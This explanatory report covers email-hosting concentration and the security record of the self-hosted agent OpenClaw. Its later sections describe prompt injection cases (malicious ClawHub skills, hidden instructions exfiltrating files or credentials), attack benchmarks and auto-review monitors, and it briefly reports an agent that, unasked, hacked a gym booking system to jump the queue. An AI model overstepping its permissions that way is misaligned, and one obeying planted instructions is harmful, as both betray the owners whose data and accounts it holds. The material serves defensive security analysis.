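In the United States, the merger guidelines of 2023 presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by enough. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the earlier guidelines, from 2010, set the level at 2,500. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, describe the change as a return to the levels in use before 2010. The two federal agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 version remains in effect, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*

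By this measure, email hosting for popular domains is less than halfway to the threshold. Estonia comes much closer. Its five largest hosts alone contribute about 1,580 points, nearly all of them from two Estonian companies.

The index is only as accurate as the shares used to calculate it, and a count of domains gives every domain the same weight. Gmail.com counts once, although Patringenaru cites an estimate of 1.5 billion Gmail users in 2021, along with 400 million for Outlook. A university with 40,000 mailboxes counts the same as the locksmith. Google and Microsoft also host a larger share of popular domains than of domains in general, and popular domains probably have more mailboxes each. Domain counts therefore almost certainly understate the two companies' share of mailboxes. If they held, say, 40% and 25% of mailboxes, they would contribute 2,225 points to the index, putting it well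 over 1,800.

Domain counts overstate how much mail a company handles when its customers rarely use their addresses. *Veiled in Clouds?*, by Henze, Sanford and Hohlfeld, checked all 154 million .com, .net and .org domains in November 2016 and found that 52% used one of 31 cloud email services. GoDaddy alone had 35%. But in a sample of 31 million messages from public archives and volunteers' mailboxes, only 13% to 25% of the mail received in 2016 had passed through any of those services. Many of GoDaddy's domains presumably got little or no mail. The sample leaned heavily on mailing lists and included the personal mail of only 20 people, so it cannot give a reliable share for email as a whole.

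Each message also has two ends. If Google and Microsoft handled 38.6% of mailboxes, the chance that a message between two randomly chosen mailboxes involved at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.386)² ≈ 62%.

If a self-hoster emails people at ten randomly chosen popular domains, there is a better than 99% chance that Google or Microsoft hosts at least one of those domains. Almost everyone who runs a mail server therefore has to satisfy the two companies' filters, even though most domains use neither company.

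### Whether spam defences caused the decline

MX records show who receives a domain's mail, but deliverability problems affect the mail it sends. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), a study of encryption in email delivery, notes that a domain can use different providers to submit, relay, filter and store its mail. The locksmith could keep the mailbox at home, pay another company to send the invoices, and still count as self-hosted in Berezin's figures. An owner whose only problem was refused mail could therefore solve it without changing the MX record.

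Many owners probably move sending and receiving at the same time, as Fenollosa did, because a subscription from Google or Microsoft covers both. SPF records, which list a domain's permitted senders, could help identify cases like his. If owners gave up self-hosting because their mail was refused, many self-hosted domains should have added an outside sender to their SPF record before changing their MX record. Berezin collects both kinds of record every day, but the article does not report whether one tends to change before the other.

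Spam also makes it harder to receive mail, because a server's owner has to filter it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how this work came to favour large providers. In the 1990s, volunteers ran shared blocklists that any server could use, and people argued in public about who belonged on them. From the mid-2000s, spammers sent mail through large networks of hijacked home computers. Defenders responded with filters trained on many customers' mail, and providers with more mail had more data to train them on.

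That history makes it plausible that owners moved to get better filtering as well as better delivery. In *Heads in the Clouds*, Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues (2021) call spam and malware filtering a significant selling point of cloud email. But an owner who only wants better filtering can hire a company like Proofpoint and keep the mailboxes on their own server. Gamba and colleagues based their narrative history on earlier research and did not measure how many owners gave up a server because of spam.

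Self-hosting was already falling between 2017 and 2021, so the rules that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 cannot have started the decline. A domain owner can also meet the DMARC rule with very little work. Berezin counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record and found a clear jump in adoption when the rules arrived. Only 46.9% of those domains enforce the standard by asking receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, and that share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the July snapshot.

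About 91,000 domains publish essentially the same one-line record, which specifies no action for receivers to take and gives no address for reports. An owner can copy that line in a minute. The slow part is building a sending history, which DNS records don't show.

Some small operators keep running their own mail servers despite delivery problems. Sean Kamath, who runs a pair of servers for family members as a hobby, commented on Berezin's article that Google usually marks mail from the servers as spam and that Hotmail claims they are on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the Hotmail message almost always refers to Microsoft's internal list, and that Microsoft sometimes removes small senders who fill in its form.

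### Office software, upkeep and security

The reasons several universities gave for moving their email had little to do with refused mail. Fiebig and colleagues followed the MX records of universities in seven countries from January 2015 to June 2021. They report that Utrecht University moved its students and staff to Microsoft to create a common platform and improve security, and that Nyenrode University wanted to unify its IT. TU Eindhoven cited a government letter that described earlier privacy concerns about Microsoft's cloud products as resolved.

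By June 2021, cloud providers received mail for 67.8% of the British universities and 52.6% of the Dutch ones, but only 8.1% of the French and 2.5% of the German ones. German universities write to the same Gmail and Outlook users as British ones and presumably face similar filters. If those filters had forced universities to give up their servers, the German share should have been far higher. Fiebig and colleagues attribute the gap to each country's higher education culture and how its universities organise their administration.

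Universities are a poor guide to small operators, though, since they have technical staff and send far more mail.

Google and Microsoft sell mail together with calendars, document tools and video calls. An organisation that buys the package for the document tools also gets hosted mail, so running its own mail server becomes an extra expense. Bundling could therefore lead an organisation to shut down a server that had no delivery problems.

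Maintenance could also push firms toward hosted email. Henze and colleagues list lower costs and less maintenance among the main reasons for moving a mail server to cloud infrastructure. Suppose a hosted mailbox costs $7 a month and an administrator costs $60 an hour (both figures are invented). A firm with ten employees would pay $840 a year for hosting, the price of 14 hours of the administrator's time. If its own server needed more than 70 minutes of work a month, hosting would be cheaper, even if every message from the server reached the inbox.

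Security adds to that work. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that organisations use to run their own mail servers. Liu and colleagues cite a report by the journalist Brian Krebs that at least 30,000 American organisations were hacked. They add that the damage could have been worse if the attackers had broken into Microsoft's own hosted service. Even so, an organisation that had to clean up its own server would still have had a strong reason to switch to a hosted service.

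### Why two companies gained the most

Even where spam defences pushed owners to stop running their own mail servers, they do not explain why so many chose Google and Microsoft, since any professional host with a good sending record would have solved the delivery problem. In Liu and colleagues' random .com sample, GoDaddy and the German company United Internet lost share between 2017 and 2021 while Google and Microsoft gained it. GoDaddy's customers already had a professional host. Some may have left because other customers had damaged the reputation of its shared IP addresses, but Google's and Microsoft's office software seems a likelier reason.

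Smaller hosts have also grown under the same filters. Seijsener found that the number of Estonian domains receiving mail through Elkdata, an Estonian company, rose from 18,828 in 2020 to 29,634 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of Swiss domains receiving mail through the Swiss company Infomaniak rose from 98,612 to 158,941. Seijsener did not test whether these customers' messages reached Gmail inboxes, but the companies would be unlikely to keep gaining customers if mail regularly went missing. A host seems to need professional staff and a fair number of customers, but it can be far smaller than Google.

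Spam defences were probably one of several causes of the decline in self-hosting, though none of these figures measures their share. They may have been the main cause for households and very small firms, as they were for Fenollosa. For universities, and probably for larger companies, office software, upkeep and security look more important.

A survey of people who had shut down a mail server could help show how much spam defences contributed to the concentration of email hosting, especially if it asked whether they would have kept the server had all their mail arrived. Spam defences could reasonably be blamed where the answer was yes. The other closures would need a different explanation, even if those people had also lost some mail.

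## OpenClaw: the security record of a self-hosted agent

OpenClaw is the personal agent most like a self-hosted mail server, and its first year offers some evidence on whether owners can keep an agent secure by themselves. Most of its security failures involved installations that owners left open to the internet, flaws in the software, or malicious add-ons. A professional host would probably have prevented most of the open installations and fixed the flaws faster. But better defaults could have provided much of the same protection, and the malicious add-ons spread through a central marketplace, so self-hosting was only partly to blame for these failures.

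### From experiment to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw as an experiment on a Mac in Vienna. Its first code dates from November 25, 2025, according to Willison (2026). Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw by the end of that week.

Use of the software surged at the same time. Installations visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines. By February 15 the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

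Steinberger joined OpenAI that month. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reported that OpenClaw would become a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw moved to a nonprofit foundation in July. Steinberger now leads a team called Claw Labs inside OpenAI, so OpenAI supports the best-known self-hosted agent as well as its own hosted agent, dots. OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August, with a simpler installer, a rebuilt browser app and contributions from 933 people.

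### Installations open to the internet

OpenClaw's Gateway, the part that stays running, has a control page that the owner opens in a browser. By default, only the machine running the Gateway can reach that page. The project advises owners who want to use the agent from elsewhere to set up a protected connection, but some opened the page to the internet instead.

As a result, a security researcher found hundreds of open control pages on January 25, according to MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The researcher could read the credentials for connected apps and take full control of the container, the partly isolated environment in which an agent ran. If the passenger with the cancelled flight had left such a page open, an intruder could have read their mail and cancelled the new booking.

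Censys counted 21,639 installations on January 31 by searching for pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" in the title. That search would have missed any installation already showing the name OpenClaw. The count is also weak evidence of break-ins, because most of the pages still required a secret token for access. An incident record, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), reports that just over 1,800 installations leaked keys, credentials or other sensitive data.

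Later counts range from 30,000 to half a million, largely because they measure different things. The total in Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* covers 13 days, so it can include installations that closed during that period. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares a February count by the company SecurityScorecard with a March 31 search of Censys data. Both identified OpenClaw by technical features of a machine's replies, a method that also detects installations whose replies don't include the name.

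The largest figure comes from a Cato Networks security executive, who looked up Censys data during an interview recounted by Claw Times. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public "watchboard" that lists whether each installation is active, so the watchboard's total probably includes inactive ones.

| Source | Date | Installations | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
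| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Pages with either of two earlier names in the title |
| Bitsight | January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 | Everything seen during the period |
| SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | February | 135,000 | Machines whose replies resembled OpenClaw's |
| CyberDesserts, from Censys data | March 31 | 63,070 | Machines that answered a scan that day |
| Cato Networks, in Claw Times | Late March | About 500,000 | "Internet-facing" installations in Censys data |
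| AI Insight Log | Undated | 250,586 | All entries on the watchboard |

Two searches of Censys data in late March gave results that differed by a factor of eight. The larger count may have included every machine with OpenClaw's usual port open, even those running other programs on it. The 63,070 figure is the safest to use for that date because CyberDesserts published the query behind it. Its inference that exposure fell by about 53% from February is less certain because the February and March figures come from different companies. Closing the port removes a machine from the count but does not change the agent's permissions.

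About half of the 63,070 installations were on servers rented from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and CyberDesserts places most of the rest with European and American cloud providers. Home routers usually block uninvited connections, so an agent on a laptop is harder to expose by accident. Renting from a large company did not protect owners who still had to choose the settings themselves.

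A professional host that put its own login in front of every control page would have prevented most of this. Better defaults could have prevented nearly as much. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation, the ordinary installation keeps the page local, but the ready-made container images, which suit rented servers, still open it to the network and leave the owner to add a login. A host's login also carries a risk, because one flaw in it could expose every customer at once.

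CNCERT, China's computer emergency team, issued a risk warning about OpenClaw (shiluqi, 2026, *A Security Analysis of OpenClaw*). Chinese authorities then moved on March 11 to stop state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing it on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report that CyberDesserts cites. Bank employees had to declare existing installations for a security review. The restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks.

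At the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. The restrictions applied to state bodies, and the Censys data suggest that commercial use on Chinese clouds continued. These figures show no sign that the rules pushed households towards hosted agents.

### Flaws in the software

The best-known flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public catalogue of software flaws, put owners at risk even if they kept the control page private. MITRE describes an attack in which the owner only had to click a malicious link for the attacker to reach the Gateway on the owner's machine, change its settings and run commands there. The counts of exposed installations therefore leave out many owners who were at risk.

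In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger says the project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, it closed 95. Steinberger complains that many reports described the agent working as intended, such as by running commands. The project was judging reports about its own code, so an outsider might have accepted more of them.

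The published reports alone come to almost five a day. If the project fixed each flaw when it published the report, an owner who updated once a month would be missing about 70 fixes on an average day. Steinberger says most of the hardening dealt with threats to installations that several people share, so many of those fixes would not matter to a household.

Keeping OpenClaw up to date was also tedious. According to the version 2.0 announcement, the project had previously put out 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. Claw Times points out that each owner has to install updates because nobody can update all installations centrally. TechSpot reports complaints through July that the Gateway sometimes failed to start after an update, which could make owners hesitate to install the next one.

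Outside researchers kept finding serious problems. Fort's company, AISLE, used an AI system to find 15 flaws within a couple of weeks in early 2026. In April the security company Cyera disclosed four more, which the project has since fixed. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) calls all four critical but rates at least one as high, a lower severity.

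An audit by the security company Trail of Bits gives a better picture of the code by late summer. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own September report, records 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. None was critical, and the project fixed every flaw it could act on. Several arose because OpenClaw checked a permission at the start of a task but did not apply it properly to later steps. An agent could also keep working after its owner had withdrawn its access.

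Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme that included the audit as a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI, which employs OpenClaw's creator, therefore backed the audit, although an outside firm reviewed the findings. The result is still encouraging for self-hosting, because it shows that a free project can get expert review that a household could never afford. The cost of finding flaws is spread across all users, like a large host's fixed costs, even though the agents run in separate homes.

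A professional host's main advantage is that it can install a fix for all its customers within hours. Automatic updates would give home users much of the same benefit, provided the updates rarely broke anything. A long-term support release, which gets security fixes but few new features, would also help. The audit's fixes went into such a release as well as version 2.0. But if an attacker found a flaw before a professional host did, all the host's customers would be at risk at once.

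### Malicious add-ons

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, add-ons that other people share through the ClawHub marketplace. MITRE found that a skill runs with all the agent's privileges. Written instructions inside a skill can therefore get the agent to hand over data, so the skill's author doesn't need to break into the owner's machine.

On January 26 researchers demonstrated an attack using a skill that contained a hidden instruction. They exploited a weakness in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, and it recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Cisco's researchers examined another skill, What Would Elon Do?, that secretly sent data to an outside server. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, reports that someone had promoted it to the top of the public catalogue. Popularity served as a kind of reputation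 in both cases and was easy to fake, much as email accounts can fake a reputation by opening and answering one another's messages.

*Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that installed programs for stealing data from Macs. In September, stack.watch listed a flaw in ClawHub itself that let people who had first published a skill for an organisation regain control of the skill, and of the trust attached to its name, after the organisation had removed them.

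According to the release note for a test version dated March 31 (OpenClaw, 2026), the software now refuses by default to install an add-on if its scanner finds dangerous code or fails to complete the scan. The owner can override the refusal.

Stricter scanning also flags harmless skills. Steinberger writes that the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month, and that around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Those authors could at least appeal to a person, which is what Fenollosa wanted from the large mail providers. The figures do not measure how many harmless skills the scanner flagged in total, or how many authors gave up without appealing.

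A company that runs agents for its customers could offer only add-ons it has checked, which would keep out most of these skills. But home users can also benefit from a well-run marketplace without moving their agents. OpenClaw users already depended on a central service for skills, and that service was badly protected. A host that controls both the agent and its catalogue also creates a new risk, because it can refuse a useful add-on and the user can't override the decision.

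### Defaults that version 2.0 left off

Version 2.0 tightened several settings. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), each approval now applies only to the exact request the owner approved, and the agent can use protected credentials without exposing them to the model. The software also rechecks an add-on's publisher and version during installation.

Sandboxing remains off by default. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake or an attack by restricting which files and programs an agent can reach. OpenClaw also runs commands on the owner's machine without asking first. In explaining its trust model, the project says this is "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because each agent serves one trusted owner. Approving every command would be tiresome, and a tight sandbox would limit what the agent could do. Shea-Blymyer, an expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, called this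 "the fundamental tension" in such systems, because more access makes them both more useful and more dangerous.

*I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a blog post, describes an October test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. By default, the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. OpenClaw's own audit command had flagged the combination of a small model, web access and no sandbox as a critical problem. OpenClaw's defaults make this setup easy to create, but owners see the warning only if they run the command.

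*Agents of Chaos* describes serious failures in six OpenClaw agents that twenty researchers attacked for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents administrator powers and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical. The first two objections seem fair if his description is right. The third is weaker, because a new owner who accepts OpenClaw's defaults has no sandbox either.

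Muse's virtual machine keeps the agent off the owner's laptop by default. A home user can get similar isolation by turning on OpenClaw's sandbox or using a spare computer. Neither arrangement protects the accounts the agent can log in to. Neither would have stopped an incident described by TechSpot, in which an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book a gym class and the agent, without being asked, hacked the booking system to jump the queue.

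Isolation also only partly protects against prompt injection, which featured in the last of MITRE's four cases. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that such dangers are inherent to AI agents and that OpenClaw introduces no new category of risk.

### Rented hosting as a middle form

Several companies rent out machines for running OpenClaw, so the owner stays in charge of the agent but hands over part of the upkeep. Cloudflare's version, Moltworker, runs the software in an isolated container and puts a login in front of the control page. The login protects against accidental exposure, and the container keeps the agent's commands away from the owner's laptop. The owner still has to install new versions and choose the skills, and a malicious skill could steal any credentials the container holds.

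Rented hosting can also have weaker settings than a home installation. E2B, which rents isolated environments for AI agents, has quick-start instructions that turn off OpenClaw's check on new devices and rely on a token instead. The names of the two settings include the words "insecure" and "dangerously". Some owners will presumably copy the instructions without noticing this.

Other companies have promised to handle security completely. In February the founder of ai.com advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" for people with no technical skills. When Willison looked at the site, visitors could only reserve a username.

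OpenClaw's design also limits how cheaply a company can host it for the public. OpenClaw's guidance says one Gateway should serve a single person or a team whose members trust each other, because the software does not protect users from hostile users on the same Gateway. A host with a million customers would therefore need a million separate installations, each with its own credentials. The host could spread the cost of expert staff over all of them, but each additional user would still cost a fair amount. A host that saved money by putting strangers on one Gateway would expose them to attacks from each other, a risk that self-hosters don't have.

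Hosted platforms built for businesses can offer more security controls. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* lists central logging, checked connections to other services and logins tied to a company's staff directory. These would help an employer find a compromised agent quickly. For a household, central logging would also mean the host keeps a record of what the agent did.

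### Whether security drove users away

There is no reliable public figure for how many people run OpenClaw now. Fort wrote in February that millions did, but gave no source in that passage. GitHub stars don't measure current use, because people can star a program without running it and rarely remove the star when they stop using it. Internet scans miss every agent on a properly protected home machine, so they would leave out the most careful owners.

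Interest seems to have fallen since the winter. TechSpot attributes this mostly to rivals such as ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout, which copied the idea and put it inside apps people already pay for. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* also calls such functions ubiquitous today. Anthropic's change to what its subscriptions cover may also have contributed. The complaints TechSpot found in July were about stability, and the remaining users mostly gave the agent modest jobs such as watching an inbox or comparing flights.

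The evidence that people left OpenClaw for convenience is stronger than the evidence that they left over security, but security may still have been a reason. Someone who read the warnings in February may have uninstalled OpenClaw without telling anyone, and a failed update is partly a security problem if the owner installed it to fix a flaw. Some of those who left also kept hosting their own agents. Reddit users now regularly recommend Hermes, another self-hosted agent, to newcomers, and some former OpenClaw users have moved to lighter copies of it.

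## Prompt injection: what a large host can and cannot fix

How well an agent resists prompt injection depends mostly on which model it calls and how tightly its software limits what that model can do. A self-hoster can have a strong model and well-built software, although some of the best filters currently come only with a company's own agent software. Large hosts have a clear advantage in one defence, noticing the same attack across many users.

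### Why planted text works

Prompt injection works because the model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one run of text. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, and train the model to ignore outside instructions. But this training creates only a tendency, which a cleverly written message can overcome.

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which planted text caused an OpenClaw agent to edit its own memory. The agent then wrote only in capital letters, even in new chats, because the changed memory carried over.

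Injection becomes dangerous when an agent can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The passenger's agent has all three abilities, since it can open the mailbox that holds the passport scan, read email from anyone and reply. Removing any one would prevent the theft of the scan but make it hard for the agent to rebook a flight.

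Prompt injection does not depend on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and that every agent that summarises those inboxes will read it.

### Where each defence runs

| Defence | What it does | Where it runs | Needs many users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the model to ignore outside orders | In the model | No |
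| Input classifiers | Flag suspicious text before the model acts on it | Agent software or a remote service | No |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the accounts and actions open to the agent | Agent software and the accounts themselves | No |
| Isolation | Limits the files and network addresses within reach | User's machine or a server | No |
| Confirmation | Asks the owner, or a second model, before a risky step | Agent software | No |
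| Detection across users | Finds the same attack in many agents | A central service | Yes |

Only a company with a lot of money can train a leading model, but self-hosters benefit from that training whenever they call the model. An OpenClaw user who picks Claude gets the resistance to prompt injection that Anthropic trained into it, while one who picks a weaker model to save money does not.

Input classifiers don't need a data centre either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a small, fast model can do this job. In February 2026, OpenClaw had a cruder defence, which put labels around some outside text to mark it as untrusted. Microsoft uses a related technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw labelled text from only some sources and that attackers could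 imitate the labels. They also found that text reached the model by several routes, which made it hard to add a filter that would catch all of it. Better software could fix both problems, whoever ran it.

Permissions and isolation limit the damage after an attack has fooled the model. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who moved OpenClaw from a main laptop to a separate Mac mini with its own email address and password account. An attacker who hijacked that agent could take only what the customer had shared with it. Anthropic has open-sourced the sandbox from Claude Code, its coding agent, so other developers can build it into their agents.

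Asking the owner to approve each step is less effective than it sounds. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and became less attentive as they received more of them. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Customers of a large host would presumably tire of approving requests as quickly as self-hosters do.

### How OpenAI runs agents like OpenClaw

OpenAI runs such agents for its own work. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists five components: trusted control-plane services, the sandbox from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, automatic review of actions, agent identity, and observability. Control-plane services usually manage an agent from outside, so that a hijacked agent cannot rewrite its own rules. Agent identity generally means giving the agent its own credentials instead of an employee's, and observability means keeping records that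 let staff see what it did.

OpenAI's developer documentation describes Codex's sandbox in two settings. In OpenAI's cloud, Codex works in an isolated container. Setup can use the network and stored secrets, but the system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the limits, and by default Codex has no network access and can change files only in its current workspace. The cloud version keeps the agent away from the user's other files, but both versions would block a simple attempt to send data out.

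A personal agent can't work offline, since it has to read email and book flights, so the review of its actions matters more. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI uses a second agent to approve or deny any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. They give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
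- The second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713.
- It denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The user therefore saw three requests instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this improves security, because users who tire of requests switch to a mode with no enforced limits. The sample does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer is also a language model, and McCauley and colleagues warn that planted text can fool a model acting as a judge.

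Much of this system is already available outside OpenAI. Codex users can turn on automatic review. Developers can rent the kind of sandbox that Codex and ChatGPT use from OpenAI, or run agents in their own cloud. A skilled self-hoster could probably assemble something similar, but most households could not. They would need a program that came with all the parts switched on. OpenClaw does not yet provide this, since its sandbox is off by default. Software also cannot replace the staff who read the records and step in when something looks wrong.

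### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's system card reports results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Its 37 scenarios include attempts to steal data, destroy it or move money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public contests, choosing ones that had worked against several models. The table gives the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

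| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most models had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection filters, so a self-hoster who calls Fable 5.1 should get much of the same resistance. Switching from a weak model to a strong one could cut the risk by a factor of 20 or more.

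*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also reports wide gaps between models in a large public contest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the attacker's harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September figure of 4.8% covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the difference.

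Attackers succeed far more often when they can practise. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios it later used for the test. With 200 attempts per scenario, the newest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's filters reduced that to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, since a real attacker rarely knows the target's setup or gets 200 attempts without anyone noticing.

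In the unfiltered test, Shade succeeded only when a different safeguard, which screens for hacking requests, had passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard had made the agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic also tested Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in 110 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the input filters with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.27% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Attempts in the same environment are not independent, so the upper bound is higher. The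 attacks also came from tests against an older model, so new ones aimed at Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

Claude Cowork runs on the customer's own computer, so its protection comes with Anthropic's software and does not require the agent to run on Anthropic's servers. But someone who calls the same model from OpenClaw does not automatically get auto mode, which gives company-built agents a real advantage.

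The quality of the filters matters too. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its first safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### What repeated exposure does to a small rate

If each hostile page has a probability p of hijacking an agent, and the pages act independently, the chance of at least one success after n pages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1%, a thousand hostile pages give

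1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula gives 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. In VentureBeat's account of tests on Opus 4.6, attacks on screen-based tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts near certainty. Attacks seem to succeed early on some tasks and almost never on others. The 63% figure for a thousand pages is therefore better treated as an upper limit, provided 0.1% is the right average.

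A household's agent would also take a long time to encounter a thousand hostile pages. Suppose it reads 200 pages a day and one page in 10,000 is hostile (both figures are invented). It would encounter about seven hostile pages a year. Its yearly chance of being hijacked would be about 0.7% if one hostile page in a thousand succeeded, and about 31% if 5% did.

A host that ran a million such agents would expect about 7,300 hijackings a year at the 0.1% rate, or about 20 a day, whether or not the attacks are independent. A household might reasonably accept this risk for its own agent, but a large host has to limit the damage from each hijacking and cannot rely on the model alone.

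### Attacks on professionally built agents

Well-funded companies have had failures too. Anthropic describes a flaw in Claude Cowork that an outsider reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

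Anthropic fixed the flaw on the user's computer, where a program inside Cowork's virtual machine now lets through only requests that carry that machine's own token. Anthropic couldn't make the same check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looked like any other customer's. In this case, software on the user's computer was more useful than a central view of the traffic.

In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Training and filters did little to stop this because the instructions appeared to come from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

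Hosted agents have also had security problems. Echoleak, the hidden email prompt mentioned earlier, worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a single phishing link could have let attackers create malicious agents in OpenAI's product. That phishing attack is better evidence about the security of hosted accounts than about prompt injection.

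Researchers disagree about how much protection better software can provide. McCauley and colleagues argue that OpenClaw failed because its developers treated security as optional, and *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) also calls for treating the problem as one of software engineering. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Evron summarises in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, think the weakness is in the models themselves, which treat all input as equal. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both views can be right, because even if no model ever becomes immune, the software still determines whether a compromised model can reach the passport scan.

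### The same model in different software

The best test of whether hosting matters would compare a hosted agent with a self-hosted one, using the same model, tasks and attacks. No published study appears to have done this. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) comes closest. It tested the same models in several OpenClaw-style programs. An attack counted as successful if it planted instructions that would persist in the agent. The table gives the success rates for attacks through skills. Each rate is based on 30 cases.

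| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 60.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |

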